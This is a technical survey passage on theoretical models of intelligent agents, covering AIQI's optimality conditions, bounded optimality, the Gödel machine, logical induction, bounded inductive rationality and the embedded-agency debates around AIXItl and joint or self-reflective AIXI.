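Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), the main agent in Kim and Lee's paper, predicts the return of each possible action, meaning the discounted reward over the next H cycles. It has no model of the environment and no planner. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with probability τ it acts at random. Its mixture contains programs that use the history to predict returns rounded down to a multiple of 1/M.

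The return from a given cycle is known only H cycles later, so AIQI rotates through N separate predictors, with N at least H. Each predictor makes a prediction every N cycles, by which time the return from its previous prediction is complete.

Kim and Lee prove that for any ε above zero, suitable settings make AIQI strongly asymptotically ε-optimal: the gap between its value and the best possible is eventually at most ε. The sufficient settings are

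$$\tau\le\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10},\qquad M\ge\frac{10}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)},\qquad \gamma^{H}\le\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10},\qquad N\ge H+\log_{\gamma}\frac{\varepsilon}{5}$$

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the agent may explore at most once in 10,000 cycles on average. It needs returns over 917 cycles, discretized in steps of 0.0001, and 1,307 predictors used in rotation. The theorem does not bound how long learning takes.

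Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic policy can guarantee a gap below 1/4 in every computable environment. Their result does not apply to AIQI, which never stops taking random actions. But permanent exploration is dangerous in environments with traps. If one of two actions leads to a trap, an agent with τ = 0.0001 has about a 63% chance of taking that action by accident within 20,000 cycles, and it counts as optimal once it is in the trap.

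The main condition, called a "grain of truth", is that the mixture must contain the exact distribution of the returns that AIQI will receive. The condition refers to itself because these returns depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on the mixture. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves query it.

AIQI also lacks AIXI's ability to learn from the actions of a bad policy. In a simplified version of Kim and Lee's counterexample, the reward for an episode is 1 if the agent takes action 1 throughout, 0 if it starts with action 1 and then deviates, and 0.2 if it starts with any other action. Suppose the data come from a policy that starts some episodes with action 1 but sticks to it in only a tenth of them. AIQI learns that starting with action 1 returns 0.1 on average, so it prefers another action.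 An agent with a model of the environment could work out that taking action 1 throughout gives a reward of 1.

Kim and Lee compared AIQI, using CTW as its predictor, with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs each. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time because it does not simulate futures. MC-AIXI-CTW had only 40 to 200 simulations per action, and Kim and Lee note that it can reach the optimum with far more computation. The tested AIQI used N = H and 9 or 13 levels of return, so the theorem does not cover it.

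### When the predictor is computable

| Agent | In place of ξ | In place of full planning | What is proved | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXItl | proofs about values under ξ | claims of policy programs | its claim is at least as high as any admitted program's | rivals within the limits l, t and l_P |
| MC-AIXI-CTW | mixture of short-memory models | sampled futures | average reward approaches the optimum | ergodic short-memory environment, exact planning |
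| Self-AIXI | ξ remains | predictions of its own actions | value under ξ approaches AIXI's | own policy in the class, sensible off-policy |
| AIQI | mixture of return predictors | predicted returns | value ends up within ε of the optimum | grain of truth, permanent exploration |

AIXItl is computable as defined, so its theorem doesn't require an ideal predictor. The theorems about Self-AIXI and AIQI don't require a class as large as AIXI's, so a designer could pick a small class whose mixture is computable. But the class must also contain the agent's own policy, or the returns that policy produces. An agent that uses CTW chooses its actions from counts over its entire history, and in general no tree of limited depth reproduces such a policy exactly. Catt and colleagues leave open which interesting classes of policies contain Self-AIXI.

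A computable agent also cannot keep AIQI's guarantee for all computable environments. One such environment rewards only the action the agent is less likely to take, which limits the agent to half of the possible reward. A computable version therefore cannot guarantee a gap below 1/2 across the full class, however good its predictor is.

CTW's prediction bound holds for a program that can be run, because the program computes its mixture exactly. If a percept is a single bit that depends on the latest two bits of the history, the expected total squared error of its predictions over a million cycles stays below 50, whatever actions the agent takes. Veness and colleagues do not prove a comparable bound on the reward of an agent that simulates 500 futures and looks four cycles ahead.

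## Other definitions of optimality for agents with limited computation

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines an agent as optimal if no other program that could run on the same computer would do better. No theorem compares MC-AIXI-CTW with those other programs. Other proposals have weaker requirements, such as that an agent change itself only when it can prove a benefit, or that no efficient rival can exploit it without limit.

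### Bounded optimality

An agent is bounded optimal if no other program would do better on its machine:

$$p_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{p\,\in\,\mathcal L_M}V(p,M)$$

Here M is the machine, $\mathcal L_M$ is the finite set of programs it can run, and V(p, M) is the expected value of running p on M, taken over a class of environments whose probabilities the designer supplies. Unlike in the theory of AIXI, the environment can change while the program calculates, so a program that acts too late achieves less value.

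Russell and Subramanian mention a chess program that would pick the right move but take $10^{50}$ times too long. Under tournament rules it would lose on time, so its value is that of a lost game. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ different programs. At least one of them has the best expected result against a given population of grandmasters, although nobody knows which.

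Their main example is a machine that sorts mail. For each letter it runs neural networks that read the postcode, and it must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Slower networks are more accurate, but the arrival time of the next letter is uncertain. A program for this machine is a list of networks to run in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the answer of the best network that has finished, or rejects the letter if none has.

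Suppose the next letter arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds. A fast network takes 2 seconds and reads 60% of postcodes correctly, and a slow one takes 5 seconds and reads 90% correctly. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1, and any other outcome is worth 0.

| Program | Expected value per letter |
|---|---|
| fast network only | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| slow network only | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
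| fast, then slow | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.57 |

The third program has the fast network's answer if the next letter arrives after 2 to 7 seconds, and the slow network's answer if it arrives later. If the next letter always arrived after exactly 6 seconds, the slow network alone would be best, with a value of 0.9.

Russell and Subramanian give algorithms that find the best sequence for any known distribution of arrival times. Their simulation used 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. When letters arrived about every 10 seconds, the best sequence scored about 7% higher per second than the best single network on the same hardware.

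They also allow the designer to train the networks from examples. If each network is within ε of the best one with its running time, and each accuracy estimate is off by at most δ, then with high probability the resulting program is at most ε + 2δ worse than the optimum. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.04 per letter. This guarantee holds after a finite number of examples.

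Russell and Subramanian concede that they built only very simple agents and that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve in a larger space of programs. In AIXI's class, if ξ supplies the probabilities and the limits l and t are large enough for a table of AIXI's actions, the best program does as well as AIXI. But Leike and Hutter's results imply that, on some universal machines, no algorithm can find such a program for every lifetime.

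### A machine that is faster by a constant factor

The best program for one computer may not be the best for a computer that is 10% faster. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser property, asymptotic bounded optimality, which allows a program a faster machine than its rivals. In the average-case form, p has this property if there is a constant c such that, for every rival p',

$$V(p,\,cM)\ge V(p',\,M)$$

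where cM is the machine M running c times as fast. The worst-case form replaces the average by the lowest value in any environment of complexity n, and the inequality only has to hold for every n above some threshold. Complexity theory makes a similar allowance when it treats two sorting algorithms as equally good although one takes three times as long.

The allowance lets a designer build a program that handles unknown deadlines. Take the best program for a deadline of 1 second, the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on, and run them one after another. Suppose another program on the slower machine acts after T seconds. One of the deadlines in the series lies between T and 2T, and the program for that deadline is at least as good as the one that acts after T seconds. Running it and all the earlier programs in the series takes less than 4T seconds on the slower machine, so a machine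 four times as fast finishes within T. In the mail-sorting simulation, such a program on the faster machine had higher throughput and accuracy than the best program for each arrival distribution tested.

For AIXItl, the required constant exists if M runs only programs of at most l bits for t steps per cycle, because a machine about $2^l$ times as fast can run them all. But this constant is about $10^{30}$ for l = 100, and Russell and Subramanian would accept a program only if the constant is not "enormous". If M also runs longer programs, a single constant has to work against all of them, and AIXItl's theorem does not cover programs longer than l bits. AIXItl's setup increases the constant further unless the designer completes it before the environment starts. With the limits used earlier, completing the setup within the first cycle would require a machine $10^{301}$ times as fast.

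Even an infinitely fast machine would not make AIXItl asymptotically bounded optimal in general, because AIXItl compares its programs' claims, while V measures reward. In the two-cycle game, AIXItl collected 0.1, but one program in its pool would have collected 0.5 on its own. AIXItl's timer counts steps, so on a faster machine it runs the same programs, receives the same claims and collects the same 0.1. If the class of environments contains only this game, AIXItl with that pool is not asymptotically bounded optimal, whatever the value of c.

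The stricter condition, that claims add up from one cycle to the next, would remove this failure. It would not help against a rival whose value is high but for which only a low claim can be proved.

### Reasoning about how much to reason

An agent could try to decide how much computation to use in choosing each action. In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should maximise expected utility minus the utility it loses by deliberating. In chess, such an agent would examine exactly the lines of play that lead to the best move it can find before its time runs out.

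Working out which lines those are also takes time. Suppose a chess program has 60 seconds for a move and two search methods, A and B. Deciding which method suits the position takes 30 seconds, which leaves 30 for the search. Deciding whether the comparison is worth 30 seconds takes time too, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian add that choosing the best computation is often harder than solving the original problem.

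Bounded optimality stops this regress by judging whole programs on their results. A designer can let "always use A", "always use B" and "compare first, then search" play a thousand games each and keep the one that wins most. The third program does reason about its own reasoning, but the 30 seconds it spends comparing count as part of its playing time. The designer doesn't have to prove that the comparison was the best use of those seconds in a particular game.

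Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, object that this moves the decision problem from the agent to its designer, who also has limited time and must choose which programs to test. This hardly matters for a mail sorter with 40 networks, because the search for the best sequence is short and its result can be used for millions of letters. For a general agent, choosing which programs to test may be most of the problem.

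### Work that pays off later

Judging whole programs also gives credit for computation that helps only with later decisions. In *From Grind to Grasp*, an agent that can do a limited amount of work has to choose between working on the present task and building something, such as a table of chess endgames, that reduces the work needed for later tasks.

The proposal compares complete plans over a fixed number of future tasks. The information a plan takes in, the storage it uses, and the work of building resources, maintaining them and doing the tasks all count against it. Suppose a table takes 1,000 units of work to build, saves 12 units per task and takes 2 units per task to maintain. It breaks even after 100 tasks, so an agent with 50 tasks ahead should not build it. The work of deciding what to build also counts, so the comparison avoids the regress in the same way as bounded optimality.

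To compare systems at more than one budget, the paper defines a system's grasp of a task as the performance levels it can reach at each work budget. One system dominates another if it can reach every level the other can, using no more work than the other needs. Both systems must receive the same amount of extra information, because a hint can replace work. For example, finding a 20-bit string by testing candidates may take about a million tests, and each bit given in advance halves that number.

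One chess engine may be ahead at one budget and another at a different budget, so neither dominates the other. Like the effective intelligence order, this relation leaves many pairs unranked, but it compares performance instead of claims. The paper does not give a general method for finding the best plan. The result also depends on how the designer weights work and storage, and on which tasks arise.

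### The Gödel machine

In Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the agent itself searches for a better program. It starts with any problem solver, however poor, and runs a proof search alongside it. According to his survey *2006* (2007), the machine's axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, what is known about the environment, and a utility function such as expected future reward. When the search finds a proof that a change to the software will increase utility, the machine makes that change. It may rewrite any part of its software, including the proof searcher.

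Schmidhuber proves what he calls a Global Optimality Theorem, which he summarises in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007). By this theorem, each rewrite is globally optimal, because the machine must first prove that it would gain nothing by continuing to look for alternatives. Suppose the current software is worth 0.5 and a rewrite A would raise this to 0.6. If the axioms imply that the machine would soon find a rewrite worth 0.9 by searching further, and that adopting A would prevent this, then there is no proof that adopting A is better, and the machine keeps searching.

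The Gödel machine's proofs establish more than AIXItl's because they must show that a change increases utility when everything that happens afterwards is counted. If the axioms are true, a change justified by such a proof cannot lead to a loss like AIXItl's in the two-cycle game.

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber claims that his machine can go beyond asymptotic optimality by also reducing the huge constants in Hutter's methods, "provided the utility of such speed-ups is provable at all". The machine could start with Hutter's fastest algorithm and later replace it with a program that avoids most of the overhead.

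But the machine has to find the proof first. An exhaustive search through 1,000-bit proofs takes about as long as AIXItl's setup. Until the search succeeds, the machine performs no better than its initial solver, and it loses the time it spends searching. The Global Optimality Theorem would still hold if the machine never rewrote itself, because it guarantees only that accepted changes are optimal given the axioms, not that there will be any or when they will come.

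Requiring proof also excludes changes that people would make on other evidence. Schmidhuber writes that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans will not find one either. This is true if humans have to prove the benefit from the same axioms, but people also judge programs such as the deep Q-network by their test scores. A Gödel machine could use such scores only if its axioms described the environment well enough for it to prove something about future utility from them.

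There is another difficulty when the new software still contains a proof searcher. To show that the new software will make good changes, the old software may have to prove that whatever the new software proves is true. If both use the same axioms, Gödel's theorem is an obstacle to this proof, as it was for AIXItl's self-checking programs.

### Logical induction

A proof search gives an agent no guidance about statements it has neither proved nor refuted. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it assumes that the reasoner already knows all logical consequences of its beliefs. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone certain of the axioms would have to give it probability 1 before calculating any digits.

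*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for reasoners that have not yet finished calculating. On each day n, the reasoner assigns statements prices between 0 and 1. A share in a statement pays 1 dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 0.3 corresponds to a probability of 30%. A slow deductive process publishes growing lists of theorems, $D_1, D_2, \ldots$. Traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. A trader is efficiently computable if computing its strategy for day n takes at most polynomial time in n.

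In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a trader exploits the reasoner if the possible values of the trader's holdings, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. The possible values on day n are what the holdings would be worth under each assignment of "true" and "false" that is consistent with $D_n$ by the rules of propositional logic. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

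Suppose the reasoner prices "the n-th digit of π is a 7" at 0.3 for every n. A trader can sell one share in each statement, collect 30 cents per share, and later pay out a dollar on about one share in ten. After 1,000 settled sales, the trader is about 200 dollars ahead. If it limits the number of unsettled sales, its possible loss stays bounded while its profit grows forever, so it exploits the reasoner. The prices therefore have to approach 0.1 unless some efficient method predicts the digits.

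Traders must respond to prices continuously. Without this rule, a trader could profit at any price for the sentence "this sentence is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents" by buying when the price is below 50 cents and selling otherwise. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones has some price in between at which it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to construct a computable reasoner that satisfies the criterion. It combines the traders into a single one, adding more of them each day, and chooses prices at which the combined trader cannot profit.

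Many other properties follow from this one criterion. The probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, and the reasoner learns patterns among statements long before it can check the statements individually. In the limit, its beliefs also dominate Solomonoff's prior, meaning they give every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the prior gives it.

These results don't show how good the prices are on a particular day. If we replaced the prices of the first million days with nonsense, the reasoner would still satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, its convergence bounds are poor, and it does not select which statements are worth thinking about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper bounds on what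 a limited reasoner can do and no useful estimates of how much computation a task needs.

### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld and colleagues apply a similar idea to decisions. In each round $k$, the agent chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward $r_k$ between 0 and 1. It competes with hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The estimates and promises resemble the claims in AIXItl, but they concern only the current round's reward and need no proof.

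A boundedly rational inductive agent must satisfy two conditions. It must not overestimate its rewards on average in the limit. If $w_k$ is its estimate in round k, then

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\;\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(w_k-r_k\right)\le 0$$

It must also have a reason for rejecting any hypothesis that keeps promising more. Let $w^{i}_k$ be the promise of hypothesis i. If $w^{i}_k$ exceeds the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, there must be a set $S_i$ of test rounds, in which the agent took the option that hypothesis i recommended, such that

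$$\sum_{k\in S_i,\;k\le n}\left(r_k-w^{i}_k\right)\to-\infty$$

as n runs through the rounds in which hypothesis i promises more than the agent's estimate. In other words, the hypothesis must have fallen short of its promises by an ever larger total.

Suppose one option in round k pays the $2^k$-th binary digit of π, and the other pays a known amount that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. A hypothesis that recommends the known amount and promises exactly that amount is always right, so its record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, each test adds about 0.01 on average to this hypothesis's record, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it either, and the same holds for promises closer to 0.5. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.5 when the known amount is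 0.4, and at least 0.6 when it is 0.6. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must earn at least 0.55 on average in the limit. It can do that only by choosing the digit when the known amount is 0.4 and the known amount when it is 0.6.

In general, if an efficient method can identify an option that guarantees a reward of at least $L_k$ in round k, the agent's average reward in the limit is at least the average of $L_k$. Unlike AIXItl's theorem, which is about claims, this result is about the rewards the agent receives. A program like the deep Q-network could also compete as a hypothesis without proving anything, as long as tests confirmed its promises.

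An agent can satisfy the criterion even in an environment that simulates the agent. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent chooses, the other would have given more, so no agent can always choose the better one. But whenever the agent tests a hypothesis that recommends the second option and predicts a reward of 1, it receives 0, so it can reject the hypothesis and learn to choose the first option.

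### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. In each round, each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much therefore lose their wealth. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance in every round, which adds up to infinity over time, so a hypothesis that has lost its wealth can eventually bid again.

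If the hypotheses use on the order of g(k) steps in round k, the agent uses on the order of g(k) · s(k) steps. Here s can be any function that grows without limit, however slowly, provided it is easy enough to compute. No agent can satisfy the criterion within the order of g(k) steps, except in trivial cases. This supports Hutter's suspicion that an agent needs more time than its rivals, but the extra factor is far smaller than $2^l$. The agent saves computation by starting with a few hypotheses and adding others later.

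An agent can satisfy the criterion and still take a very long time to adopt a better hypothesis. In one allowance rule that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, hypothesis i receives $1/(k\,i^2)$ in round k. Suppose an established hypothesis bids 0.4 in every round, and the hundredth hypothesis would earn 0.5. The hundredth cannot outbid the established one until its allowances add up to 0.4, which takes about $10^{1737}$ rounds. An agent with an allowance of $1/(\sqrt{k}\,i^2)$ also satisfies the criterion and reduces this to about four million rounds, but it allows more overestimation early on.

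Oesterheld and colleagues write that a theory of how an agent can best use, say, 10 hours of computing on any given problem "cannot exist", so they settle for agents that learn to decide well in the limit. Bounded optimality does define the best use of 10 hours, but only for a given machine and class of environments, and it provides no general method for finding that best use.

The criterion also considers only the reward of the current round. In the two-cycle game, it would favour action B, which gives a reward of 0.5 at once, over A, which gives no reward until the next cycle. A designer can avoid this by treating each complete game as one round and each plan for the game as an option, but this does not work if the agent's life never divides into separate games. Testing hypotheses can also be dangerous, as with Thompson sampling. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a reward of 1 for entering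 a trap, the agent has to test it, even if the trap lowers all later rewards.

### What each definition requires

| Definition | Optimal among | Budget | Judged by | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXItl theorem | programs within l and t that have a short proof of validity | t steps per cycle for each rival, about $2^l\cdot t$ for AIXItl | claims | in every cycle after the setup |
| Bounded optimality | all programs the machine can run | the same machine for all | expected value in a given class of environments | from the start |
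| Asymptotic bounded optimality | all programs the machine can run | a machine c times as fast as the rivals' | average or worst-case value | from the start (average case), or above some complexity (worst case) |
| Grasp dominance | the systems compared | every work budget, with equal extra information | performance on the task | at every budget compared |
| Gödel machine | possible changes to its own software, including later ones | its own computing time, including the proof search | provable gain in utility | at each rewrite, if there is one |
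| Logical induction | polynomial-time traders | no fixed limit for the reasoner | whether a trader can profit without limit | in the limit |
| Bounded inductive rationality | hypotheses within a given order of computing time | slightly more than the hypotheses use | rewards compared with promises | in the limit |

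## When the agent's own computation is part of its environment

The guarantees for AIXI and AIXItl assume that the agent affects its environment only through its actions. But a physical computer gives off heat, other machines can read or copy its memory, and radiation or an opponent can alter its program.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him. The paper calls such an agent a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that the mind is separate from the body.

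AIXI's action rule contains this separation because it takes a maximum over every later action. AIXI therefore plans as if it will choose all its later actions itself, and the formula doesn't allow for a damaged machine choosing some of them instead. AIXItl makes the same assumption when it judges a policy program p by $V^{p}_{\xi}$, the reward p would collect if p supplied every later action and the environment responded only to those actions.

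### The Precommitment game

In 2014 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that an AIXItl running on a computer inside its environment is not superior to all other programs with the same limits t and l. His example is set in Botworld, a grid world where each robot carries a small computer and can inspect the memory registers of other robots' computers.

The game has two cells and lasts five steps. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth \$1. Another robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with cargo worth \$100 and shields that Rob cannot break in time. The player programs Rob, and the player's score is the total value of what the robots in the left cell hold after step 5.

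Omega's program gives up the \$100 cargo only if Rob has committed itself to giving up the \$1 cargo in return. Omega cannot simulate Rob's large computer, so it reads only the first eight registers. They must contain a fixed pattern of instructions, which make Rob wait, drop its cargo in the next step, and wait again. The other registers may contain anything, including a program that takes over after the second wait. This check may reject a robot that would have kept the bargain, but it never accepts one that would not. The winning play is as follows:

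1. Rob moves to the right cell.
2. Rob writes the required pattern into its first eight registers, and Omega reads them.
3. Rob drops the \$1 cargo and Omega drops the \$100 cargo.
4. Rob picks up the \$100 cargo and leaves the other for Omega.
5. Rob returns to the left cell and scores 100.

A robot that keeps its own cargo and ends in the left cell scores 1.

Suppose Rob's computer runs AIXItl, reading percepts from the input register and writing actions to the output register. The game repeats, and the machine keeps its memory between games, so AIXItl can learn the rules. But none of its actions changes the registers that hold its program, so those registers never contain the pattern and Omega never trades. AIXItl therefore cannot score more than 1, however large l and t are and however often the game repeats. AIXI would fail for the same reason in a version of Botworld with uncomputable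 machines.

AIXItl would fail even if it took the same five actions as the winning program, because Omega would still find the wrong contents in the registers. In the theory of AIXI, the environment's response depends only on the history of actions and percepts, so two agents that always act alike have the same expected reward. Here the winning program scores 100 and AIXItl would score 0, because AIXItl would drop its own cargo and get nothing in return. The value of a policy therefore depends on the machine that runs it as well.

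The AIXItl theorem still holds in Soares's game, because it compares claims made after the same history, not rewards. The game is a counterexample to the stronger reading, that AIXItl collects at least as much reward as any rival within its limits. The two-cycle game was already a counterexample to this reading, even though the agent's computation there was separate from its environment. A stricter condition on claims removed the loss in that game, but no condition on claims would help Rob.

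### An opponent with a thermometer

One could object that opponents seldom read each other's programs. Soares therefore describes a second game, in which the opponent only measures heat. Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect:

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2 each | 1 each |
| Rob exploits | Rob 3, Omega 0 | 1 each |

Exploiting Omega requires a long computation, which warms Rob's machine. Omega defects exactly when it detects this heat, so an agent that cooperates without much calculation gets 2. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs in every cycle, whichever action it then takes, so it gets 1, and raising l and t only produces more heat.

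One critic suggested that Rob could calculate hard in every round and still cooperate most of the time, so that Omega could no longer learn anything from the heat. If Rob cooperated in more than half of the rounds, Omega would then do better by cooperating, given these payoffs. Soares answered that Omega in his game openly follows a fixed rule and does not reconsider it. Against that rule, an agent has to stay cool to get 2.

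### Replies to Soares

Some critics said the winning program in the Precommitment game succeeds because its author knew the rules. An agent that could rewrite its own program but knew nothing about the game would probably replace itself with something useless before it found the right pattern. Soares agrees that the winning program is hardly a rational agent. But Soares thinks an ideal agent should eventually find out what Omega requires, because Rob can play any number of games and read Omega's program.

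The objection does not defend the claim that Soares attacks, because that claim requires AIXItl to be superior to every program within its limits, including programs whose authors knew the answer. Hutter's theorem also covers such programs if their claims are provably valid, and a program can meet this condition by always claiming 0.

Another critic proposed running AIXItl on a virtual machine. In each cycle, AIXItl's action would be a whole program for Rob's computer instead of a single move. The robot would save a backup of AIXItl, run the program, and restore the backup. The programming language would allow only programs that halt and cannot access the backup, so AIXItl could not damage itself by experimenting. Omega reads only eight registers, so the backup could occupy the others, and AIXItl could learn to output the program that scores 100.

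This reply relies on the designer being free to choose the set of actions. The theorem compares AIXItl with policies that choose from the same set. If the actions are single moves through the output register, no policy can make the trade, and AIXItl's score of 1 is the best available. If the actions are whole programs, AIXItl can make the trade too. Soares's comparison lets the rival control Rob's entire memory but lets AIXItl control only one register.

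Soares agrees and says this is his point. Any agent that people build will be a physical machine, and its program will be an output that AIXItl's theory ignores. He says that if AIXItl could overwrite its own program, it might stop being AIXItl after the first cycle, and the proofs about AIXItl would no longer apply. The backup avoids this problem only if nothing else interferes with it. The critic concedes that AIXItl would have no control over the backup and would not understand that it might die. The virtual machine does not help in the heat game either, because AIXItl has to compute before it can output any program.

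Soares and his critics also discussed what AIXI can learn about its own hardware. The mixture ξ includes programs that simulate a physical world containing a robot that moves as the agent directs. An agent with a camera and a mirror could come to give such programs a high weight. In some of these programs, damage to the robot's computer cuts off the agent, and another part of the simulated world then controls the robot.

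Soares objects to how AIXI plans, but does not deny that its learning rule can pick up such facts. He says AIXItl might notice that the contents of its memory match its calculations, but would not pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from altering that memory, because it assumes it will go on acting as AIXItl.

This claim is too strong because the programs in which damage cuts off the agent also count towards expected reward. Suppose that a cosmic ray is certain to strike unless the agent gives up 1 unit of reward for a shield, and that losing control would reduce its reward by 50. The shield increases expected reward if programs in which the ray cuts off the agent make up more than 2% of the weight. If there is only one such program and one in which the ray does no harm, the first exceeds this threshold if it is at most 5 bits longer than the second.

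Soares's worry is justified if the agent cannot recover from its first accident. The agent then has no experience from which to correct its weights, so they must be right from the start. His argument relies on the fact, which his critics accepted, that guarantees about reward in the true environment usually require that no mistake is permanent. His critics rely on the breadth of ξ's class, but every program in that class is computable, so none can contain an exact copy of AIXI, damaged or intact.

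### Predicting actions and percepts together

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is an informal survey of such obstacles and gives no theorems about an agent that overcomes them. An embedded agent's environment is not simply a function from its actions to its percepts. The agent's model of the world has to fit inside the world, so limited computation is part of the problem. The agent also has to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change and can work against each other.

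Wyeth and Hutter made some of the failures precise. They studied joint AIXI, which removes the separation between agent and environment in the most direct way. It applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, so the programs in its mixture must predict the agent's actions as well as the percepts.

The agent's actions then become evidence about the environment. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. The first says the agent will take action R with probability 0.9 and that R yields a reward of 1. The second gives R a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 0. AIXI values R at 0.5. Joint AIXI values it at 0.9, because taking R raises the first hypothesis's weight to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. This reasoning makes sense when the environment contains a copy of the agent, since the agent's choice indicates what the copy will do.

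But joint AIXI can fail to learn a trivial environment. Suppose each percept repeats the agent's last action, which is either 0 or 1. AIXI's mixture always assigns the resulting percepts at least a fixed probability, such as $2^{-20}$ if this environment has a 20-bit program. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability the joint mixture assigns to the percepts falls to zero.

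The proof uses a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before it. For some of these sequences, Solomonoff's prior infinitely often gives the repeated bit a probability below some fixed number less than 1, say 0.9, so the product of these probabilities is zero.

Rescaling the joint probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1 fixes this case. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled mixture learns to predict any deterministic environment in AIXI's class that never stops, whatever actions the agent takes. So in the example, the original mixture keeps giving weight to the possibility that no further bit will come, but it does not keep expecting the wrong bit.

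The harmful sequence of actions is not computable, and in the proof an adversary chooses it. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would produce such a sequence itself, or whether the positive result extends to environments that involve chance. Both results concern agents with unlimited computation.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also uses joint AIXI to illustrate what goes wrong. Joint AIXI's policy is probably not lower semicomputable, so the history it produces may come from a distribution outside the class it learns with, even if the environment is lower semicomputable.

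The paper's own framework is for several agents that predict themselves and each other. In a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with the same program, each would gain by defecting if the other's choice were fixed. But the two always make the same choice, so both do better if they cooperate. An agent that treats its own action as independent of the environment misses this. The paper shows that agents with a Solomonoff prior can form consistent predictions of one another. That prior is not computable, so this result also places no limit on the agents' computation.

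### Agents that predict themselves

A reflective oracle, which Kim and Lee used for AIQI, brings an agent into the class of programs it learns about. Wyeth and Hutter consider the resulting agent, reflective AIXI, an excellent way to handle embeddedness, but they say its main limitation, a serious one, is that it requires unlimited computation. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program with access to random bits can approach this agent's behaviour in the limit.

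Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, combines the oracle with joint prediction. His agent, self-reflective AIXI, chooses only its current action and predicts its later ones. He deliberately leaves computation unlimited. An agent with AIXI's computing power would never need a calculator or a scratchpad, so he no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with limited computation. But he thinks some problems, such as an environment that corrupts the agent's program, have little to do with computational limits.

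Wyeth considers the heat game a poor example. An approximation of AIXI that controls what its hardware computes would learn the effects of heat as it learns any other consequence of its actions. The game is an unfair test for an approximation that lacks this control, though it could still learn to predict that it will heat up. AIXItl lacks this control because its algorithm fixes which programs it runs in each cycle.

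A better example, in his view, is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and causes wrong actions. Suppose a task in such a room gives a reward of 1 if the robot does it correctly and 0 otherwise, a task outside gives 0.6, and radiation makes half of the robot's actions in the room wrong. If the history records actions as the robot carried them out, ten visits might include five correct actions with a reward of 1 and five wrong ones with a reward of 0. AIXI concludes that the correct action earns 1, plans to take it next time, and goes back in. Self-reflective AIXI predicts from the same history that it will act correctly half of the time, so it values the room at 0.5 and stays outside.

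An agent that predicts its own actions may also distrust itself without good reason. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent could easily swim to a better island, but it never jumps in because it is not sure it would then choose to swim. Self-AIXI had the same problem in the two-cycle game.

Wyeth tried to prove that enough self-trust solves this problem. His theorem was that, in a deterministic environment, an agent comes within ε of the optimal value if it gives a weight of at least 1 − δ to the true environment combined with its own policy, for small enough δ. He has since marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated.

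For example, suppose the agent in the two-cycle game always takes B and gives 99% of its weight to the correct hypothesis about the game and itself. Under that hypothesis it never takes A, so only the other 1% determines what it expects after A. If this 1% contains the same wrong prediction that misled Self-AIXI, the agent keeps taking B, as the correct hypothesis predicted, and misses the reward of 1.

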